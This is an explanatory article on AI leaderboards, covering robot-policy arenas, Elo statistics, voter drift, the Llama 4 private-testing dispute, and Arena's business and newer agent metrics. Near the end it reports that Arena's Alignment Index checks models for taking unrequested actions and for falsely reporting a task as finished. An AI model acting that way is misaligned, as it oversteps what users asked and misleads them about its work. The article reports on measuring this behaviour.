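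Under the model, difficulty alone does not change which policy is more likely to win. Suppose A succeeds at 60% of moderate tasks and B at 40%. A alone succeeds in 36% of comparisons and B alone in 16%, a ratio of 2.25 to 1. On much harder tasks, the same difference in strength might mean success rates of 6.3% and 2.9%. Far fewer comparisons then have a single winner, but the ratio is still about 2.25 to 1. The formula's main addition is the ψ terms, which allow a policy to be better at some tasks and worse at others. These terms are so numerous that, with the paper's default of 60 groups, the model has more than 540 values to estimate from 612 comparisons. A penalty on large values keeps the model from overfitting the votes.

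Atreya and colleagues could check their ranking against a reference, which chat arenas rarely can. After each comparison, the evaluator also ran and scored the other five policies on the same task. That produced 4,284 runs, and the reference ranked policies by their average progress score. The table shows how closely each method's scores matched the reference.

| Method | Pearson correlation with the reference |
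|---|---|
| Conventional test on fixed tasks | 0.69 |
| RoboArena votes, Elo | 0.90 |
| RoboArena votes, Bradley-Terry | 0.97 |
| RoboArena votes, Bradley-Terry with task groups | 0.98 |
| RoboArena progress scores, averaged | 0.98 |

Most of the improvement over the conventional test came with the plain Bradley-Terry model, so the variety of tasks mattered far more than the extra statistics. But the comparison favours RoboArena, because its votes and the reference cover the same tasks, and two in every seven runs in the reference are the ones the evaluators voted on. The conventional test used 17 other tasks, with 44 runs per policy. The experiment shows that comparing two policies per task can recover the ranking that testing all seven would give. To show that the ranking holds for new tasks, the researchers would need a reference built from separate tasks.

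RoboArena has since grown and become a standard for checking other tests. Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026) lists 3,883 evaluation sessions and 10,783 runs up to July 2026. NVIDIA supports its own robot benchmark by reporting that the benchmark's ranking correlates strongly with RoboArena's scores, much as developers of chat tests cite Chatbot Arena.

In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out three limits of this approach. RoboArena used only one type of robot. Evaluators choose their own tasks, which makes it hard to measure the effect of changing one factor, such as the lighting. Projects that rely on students and volunteers are also hard to keep going. RoboColosseum hired up to 30 full-time operators, who made 5,699 comparisons of eight systems on four types of robot at 124 sites.

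Its operators still say which run was better, but the main rating uses only whether each system completed the task. Unlike the Arena's rating, it can therefore distinguish a task that both systems completed from one that both failed. The ranking varied by robot, with GPT-6 Astra highest on the arm that RoboArena used and Claude Opus 5.5 highest on two others.

Nguyen and colleagues also showed that a relative score can be a poor measure of reliability. Across six kinds of task, MolmoAct2, a specialised robot policy, had an expected score of 58% to 77% against an average system but completed only 6% to 13% of the tasks. No other system completed more than 13% of the tasks of any kind.

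### Why scores from different arenas cannot be compared

In 2025, GPT-4o's image generator, which OpenAI sells to developers as GPT Image 1, appeared on three of the image leaderboards.

| Arena | Date of results | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | April 2025 | Second, 1 point behind the leader |
| AI Arena | August 2025 | More than 60 points behind the leader |
| K-Sort Arena | September 2025 | First |

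The arenas differed in their voters, prompts and competing models. Seedream 3.0, Imagen 4 Ultra and Qwen-Image were not in K-Sort Arena's top eight, so GPT-4o's first place there did not mean that it had beaten them.

Scores are no easier to compare across arenas than ranks, even when both arenas use the chess scale, because each arena sets its own baseline. Huang and colleagues set the average model in RSI Arena to 1,000. NVIDIA's chatbot did not change between the two rounds, yet its style-adjusted rating fell from about 1,095 to about 1,060, mainly because the chatbots around it had improved. RoboColosseum centres its ratings on 1,500, so a score of 1,100 would be far below average there but above average in RSI Arena.

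Even the differences between ratings depend on how an arena treats ties. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), which ranks robot policies by human votes on simulated runs, leaves ties out when fitting its ratings, while the Arena counts each tie as half a win. Suppose A wins 30 comparisons, B wins 20 and 50 are ties. If ties count as half-wins, A's win rate is 55% and it leads by 35 rating points, but if ties are left out, its win rate is 60% and it leads by 70.

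### What small arenas lose

A rating's margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes. Against evenly matched opponents whose own ratings are known, n votes give a 95% margin of roughly 680/√n points. Seedream 3.0 had about 17,000 votes on Artificial Analysis, so the formula gives 5 points, close to the published 6. The Arena requires 1,000 votes before it lists a model, which gives a margin of about 22 points. RSI Arena's first round averaged about 145 votes per chatbot, which gives more than 55 points. An arena of that size can tell a good chatbot from a poor one but cannot rank close rivals.

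Correcting for bias is also difficult in small arenas. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of an answer's length at 0.17 in the first round, with an interval that included zero, and at 0.39 in the second. The Arena's published figure was 0.25. Longer answers won most of the time in the first round, but there were too few votes to show whether length mattered once other features of style were taken into account.

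RoboColosseum's results show that a ranking takes many comparisons to stabilize. Random subsets of about 1,100 comparisons put 90% of the pairs of systems in the same order as the full data, and reaching 95% took about 4,750. The true accuracy is probably lower, because the full ranking includes the votes in each subset. Nguyen and colleagues also split the sites into two halves and ranked the systems separately in each. The two rankings agreed on about 85% of pairs for two of the robots but only 59% for a third, where chance would give 50%. Choosing the most uncertain pairs, as the Arena does, cut the number of comparisons needed for 90% agreement from about 1,000 to between 400 and 500.

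A ranking's stability depends on more than the number of votes. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, looked for the smallest changes to the data that would alter the rankings from seven sets of comparisons, five from AI evaluation and two from sport. In the worst case, changing a tiny fraction of a sample of about 57,000 Arena votes was enough to replace the top model. Those votes were selected for their influence, and changing the same number at random barely affected the order.

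The most stable ranking came from one of the smallest sets, about 3,400 expert judgments of answers to MT-Bench. Oyarhoseini and colleagues credit the experts' care, though MT-Bench also compared only six models, which differed widely in strength. WebDev Arena, the Arena team's site for comparing web applications, had three times as many votes but a much less stable ranking. Yet its first place was harder to overturn than first place in the far larger Arena sample. The top position and the overall order can therefore differ in reliability, and an arena's total number of votes is a poor guide to how reliable either one is.

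## "Arena Elo" as a measure of AI progress

When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it announced a "breakthrough score of 1501 Elo" on the Arena. Fortune listed that figure first among the model's results, and the education company DeepLearning.AI headlined its report *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)*. Chinese news sites print weekly tables of the scores. At least one prediction market, where people bet on which company will have the best model, pays out according to the Arena's text score. The company behind the Arena encourages this use of its scores. Its home page is titled "The Official AI Ranking", and in a January press release it described itself as "redefining how the world measures the progress of AI" (LMArena, 2026).

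Arena Elo is easy to repeat because it gives nearly every well-known model one figure on one list, and anyone can grasp that higher is better. A score of 40% on a set of mathematics problems is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the problems are, and the next model's results may come from a different set. The Arena list also changes often enough to be news. Arena's changelog records new entries on four of the first seven days of October 2026.

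### A year of top scores

If the score measures progress, the top score should have risen a good deal since Gemini 3. The March figure below comes from Codesota's *The Arena Ledger* (2026), which copies Arena's tables, and the last figure comes from the leaderboard Arena (2026) published on 18 November. The right-hand column shows each score's lead over 1501 as a share of votes, converted with the rating formula.

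| Date | Top text score | Expected share of votes against a model at 1501 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1501 | 50% |
| March 2026 | 1502 | 50% |
| Early September 2026 | 1507 | 51% |
| 18 November 2026 | 1526 | 54% |

The percentages are valid only if all four scores lie on one fixed scale, and the scores may not. Arena refits every rating as votes and models arrive, which can move the whole list up or down. The company also changes its adjustments, and it added two corrections for voter bias in May 2026, between the second and third rows of the table. A new model's first score is preliminary, and a preliminary score that tops the list is more likely to be too high than too low, because which model comes first depends partly on luck.

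Comparing two models on the same day's list avoids most of these problems. Claude Opus 4.6 led the list in March with a score of 1502. In November it scored 1503, level with or just above two of Anthropic's later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7. The new leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, was 23 points ahead, which means it would win about 53% of votes against Claude Opus 4.6. By this measure, the best chatbots improved very little in eight months.

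Other measures moved much faster. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. If the professional is treated as an opponent of fixed strength, the rating formula puts the best agent 636 points behind in 2025 and 61 behind a year later, a gain of about 575 points. The conversion is rough, partly because the index counts a draw as a success, but the text leaderboard's top score rose by only 25 points over much the same period.

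The likely explanation is that Arena's text leaderboard is meant to answer the question at its head, "Which model is the best at everyday chat?" The best models of 2025 could already handle most everyday requests, so a model that has since learned to finish a week-long project has few chances to show it in a short conversation. In Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21% on the freelance projects, half of Fable 5.2's score. On the creative writing leaderboard of 22 November, Arena (2026) placed the same two models 7 points apart, which means the higher-rated one would be expected to win about 51% of votes between them. Creative writing is a different skill from freelance work, but a reader who knew only the Arena scores would think the two models almost interchangeable.

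### Voters became harder to please

Users often complain that a chatbot has got worse, but the model, the users or both may have changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, isolated changes in users by studying only models that stayed the same, either dated versions that a company had promised not to change or open models whose files anyone can download. They found 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of such models between May 2023 and August 2024.

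The share of "both are bad" votes for a given pair of models rose by an estimated 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. It rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in each of 2023 and 2024, going from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether something other than the voters had caused the rise. It was nearly as large, at 1.63 points, after they adjusted for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty, and it was still 1.30 points on easy English prompts. It also appeared when they compared the same voter's votes months apart, although they could identify voters only by network address. People who arrived later were harsher from their first vote. The data did not include the text of the prompts, so requests may have become slightly harder in ways the adjustment missed, but rising standards are the better explanation.

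The choice between two answers was much more stable. In 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes, meaning votes for one answer or the other, showed no trend (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). In 2023 the share fell in the first months of the record, when there were few votes and few models, and then levelled off.

Between May 2023 and August 2024, the average rating of the models on the site rose by 245 points. A model drawn from the August 2024 battles would be expected to score 78% against one drawn from the May 2023 battles. Yet the share of battles in which voters rejected both answers went from 19.4% to 20.6%, so that share is a poor measure of AI progress.

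This supports the Arena's decision to rank models by comparisons and undermines any use of absolute verdicts from different dates. As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose keeping some unchanged models in circulation and measuring how opinion of them drifts. When they estimated the drift using other models' battles and subtracted it, the average monthly rise for a given model fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

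Their result also raises a problem for the ratings, which they do not discuss. The Arena's released code counts "both are bad" votes as ties, as do Chen and colleagues when they compute ratings. Suppose the stronger of two models wins two-thirds of the decisive votes. If 65% of all votes are decisive, it leads by about 76 points. If that share drops to 51%, about as large a fall as the one in 2024, the lead shrinks to 60 points, even though the model still wins two-thirds of the decisive votes. Under this rule, rising standards compress the scale, so a 25-point gap today may reflect a clearer preference than it did three years ago.

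### Private testing and the Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025 Meta launched its Llama 4 models and advertised a score of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it second on the Arena. The score came from an experimental version Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. The Arena's team said Meta should have made this clearer, released more than 2,000 of the battles for inspection, and announced a rule change meant to make evaluations fair and reproducible. The downloadable version came 32nd when the team tested it.

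Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the episode was part of a wider problem. They examined about 2 million battles and 243 models, and found that a few companies could test many unreleased versions on the Arena, see the scores and publish only the best. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

Testing many versions and publishing the best result raises the score even if all the versions are equally good. With 27 such versions, the luckiest will on average score about two standard errors above its true strength. If each has 1,000 votes, this adds about 22 points, almost as much as the top text score gained in the year after Gemini 3. With 10,000 votes each, it adds about 7 points, and further votes after release gradually remove the gain. Luck is therefore a smaller problem than what a company learns about voters' preferences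 by trying 27 versions that differ in style.

Singh and colleagues also complained that access to data was unequal. Companies receive prompts and votes from the battles in which their models appear, and the Arena selected some companies' models far more often than others. By the paper's estimate, OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models had together received 8.9%. To test whether the data helped, Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures with increasing shares of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The experiment shows that the data helps with Arena prompts, but because Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge, it doesn't show how many human votes the training would win.

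"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that the Arena had stopped showing 205 of 243 models, though it listed only 47 as retired. Most of the models it dropped without notice were open. A retired model is never compared with newer ones, so its rating depends on old opponents and on what visitors asked at the time.

Most of the paper's senior contributors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained to the Arena about how rarely its model appeared. The paper discloses this. Ion Stoica told TechCrunch that the study contained inaccuracies and questionable analysis. The Arena replied publicly that it is not unfair to one company if another chooses to submit more versions, and that publishing scores for models nobody can use makes no sense. It was more receptive to criticism of how it selects models for battles.

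The first part of the reply is a partly convincing answer to rival developers if they all know the rule, but Singh and colleagues say that some did not. It does little for readers of the leaderboard, who see one score and cannot tell whether it is the only one or the best of 27. Singh and colleagues asked the Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to cap the number of versions, for example at three at a time. The Arena kept private testing and has been open about its scale. In an April 2025 post, it reported more than 300 pre-release tests, alongside some 400 public models. That August, Google's image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image appeared on the site under the codename "nano-banana", which became its popular name.

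### Does one score fit every pair and every voter?

Even with perfectly fair testing, a single score might describe the votes badly. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked at pairs of closely related models. Two versions of one model give similar answers, so a voter compares them on the few points where they differ, and the better version should win more often than its general popularity suggests. To test this, they multiplied the rating gap between related models by a factor k:

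log-odds that A beats B = k × (strength of A − strength of B)

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that k is 1 for every pair. Using 1.8 million votes from 2023 and 2024, excluding ties, Bakshi and colleagues estimated that k was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes of the same model and 1.12 for other models from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, compared with the 60.3% implied by the two models' results against other models.

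A developer who relies on the scores to tell whether a new version beats the old one will therefore tend to underestimate the difference. But the effect is modest. A factor of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%. When Bakshi and colleagues counted ties as half-wins, as the Arena does, the three factors fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. Correcting for the effect barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

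Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed about 89,000 decisive votes on 52 models from 2025, with prompts in 116 languages. They ranked the models separately for each language, language family and kind of task, and found that the order varied widely. Grok 4, one of the top five overall, came last for the Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew.

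Their headline figure is coverage, the share of votes in which a ranking gave the winner at least some chosen probability of winning. At one such threshold, the overall ranking covered 21% of votes, while a set of five rankings covered 96%. But the set covers a vote if any one of its rankings does, and nobody has to say in advance which one applies. Suppose one ranking gives A a 70% chance of beating B and another gives B a 70% chance. Together they cover every vote between A and B, even if both are wrong. Some of the 96% must come from counting votes this way.

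Two of their other figures also sound worse than they are. They report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, because each is offset by another voter's preference for the other model in the same pair. If a model wins 64 votes out of 100, 36 votes on each side cancel, for a total of 72, so the figure is what one would expect among models of fairly similar strength. They also say that the top model on the Arena, 50 points ahead of the fiftieth, would beat it only 53% of the time. On the chess scale that Arena uses, a 50-point lead means a 57% win rate.

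The finding about language probably holds despite these objections. Rankings by language separated the models more sharply than rankings fitted to random groups of votes, which would not happen if language made no difference. The size of the effect is uncertain because some groups had as few as 50 votes for ranking dozens of models, and small samples exaggerate gaps. Someone choosing a model for Arabic speakers has good reason to doubt both the overall score and a ranking based on so few votes.

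### What the founders say the votes are for

Contrary Research, an investor's research arm, lists Chiang as the company's chief technology officer, Angelopoulos as chief executive and Stoica as an adviser. It describes their original aim as building an evaluation that reflects how people really use language models. All three discussed that aim with Anjney Midha, a partner at the investment firm a16z, which has invested in the company. According to the interview notes in *Beyond Leaderboards* (Midha, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025), they explained why fresh, subjective data is crucial to making AI reliable, which implies that the votes are worth collecting because they are subjective.

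Angelopoulos has made two different claims for the site, one about measurement and one about representation. According to Mexico Business News' *LMArena Hits US$1.7 Billion Valuation After Series A Round* (2026), he said that finding out how useful AI really is means giving it to real users. In *$100M in eight months*, he told users that their votes were "guiding AI towards your values" and compared the site to a democracy, "because voting is the mechanism that allows us to represent people".

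The evidence fits the second claim better than the first. Votes show which answers the Arena's visitors prefer, but not necessarily which answers are useful, since a visitor who asks for medical advice or a legal argument may not find out for weeks whether the answer helped. The comparison with democracy also has a weakness, because visitors are self-selected and some vote far more than others. In the data that Chen and colleagues used, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes.

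### The business and the move beyond votes

In September 2025 the company launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that sells detailed analysis of model performance to model developers and other businesses. By June 2026 its annualised revenue had passed $100 million, according to Angelopoulos, who also reported more than 10 million monthly visitors and 82 million votes. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that customers pay for what they use rather than by subscription, so the annualised figure extrapolates from recent sales and the revenue may not recur. In October the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

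When LMArena relaunched its website in May 2025, it promised to always be "a neutral, open, community-driven space". It now earns money from some of the developers it ranks. Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest because bond issuers pay for their ratings. The available evidence doesn't show that paying customers get better scores, and the company's value depends on people believing that they don't. But the business gives it a reason to keep large developers happy, and Singh and colleagues had already accused it of favouring them before it had anything to sell.

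The company has meanwhile begun to measure things that voters cannot easily judge. In 2026 it opened Agent Arena, where people give an AI agent a job such as writing a program or analysing a file. Instead of setting two agents side by side, the site picks one model at random to run each session. Arena (2026) describes five measures in its first version:

- whether the user marked the task as a success
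- whether the user praised the work more than complained about it
- whether the agent fixed a mistake when the user pointed it out
- how many commands the agent needed to recover from an error in the command line
- whether it tried to use a tool that does not exist

A model's score on each measure is its average result minus the average for all models, weighted equally. If users approve 70% of one model's tasks and the average for all models is 60%, its score is +10 points. The comparison is fair because models are assigned at random, so each gets a similar mix of users and tasks. Subtracting the average also corrects for rising standards, because users who have become harsher will be harsher towards all the models. Like the Arena score, however, this score depends on which other models are included. If better models join and the average rises to 65%, the first model's score falls to +5 even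 though its work has not changed. The score therefore cannot show how far agents have improved since last year, although the approval rates and error counts behind it might, if Arena published them by date.

Arena released an Alignment Index with its October funding announcement. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, the index checks whether a model takes actions nobody asked for, attributes facts or statements to the wrong source, or falsely reports that it has finished a task. Arena calls the last of these deceptive completion, and votes are a poor way to catch it because a user who believes the false report will be pleased with the result.

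The first Alignment Index ranked models differently from the text leaderboard. Several OpenAI models were near the top, while Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth. On the text leaderboard of 18 November, Opus 5.5 came fifth, and OpenAI had no model in the top ten.
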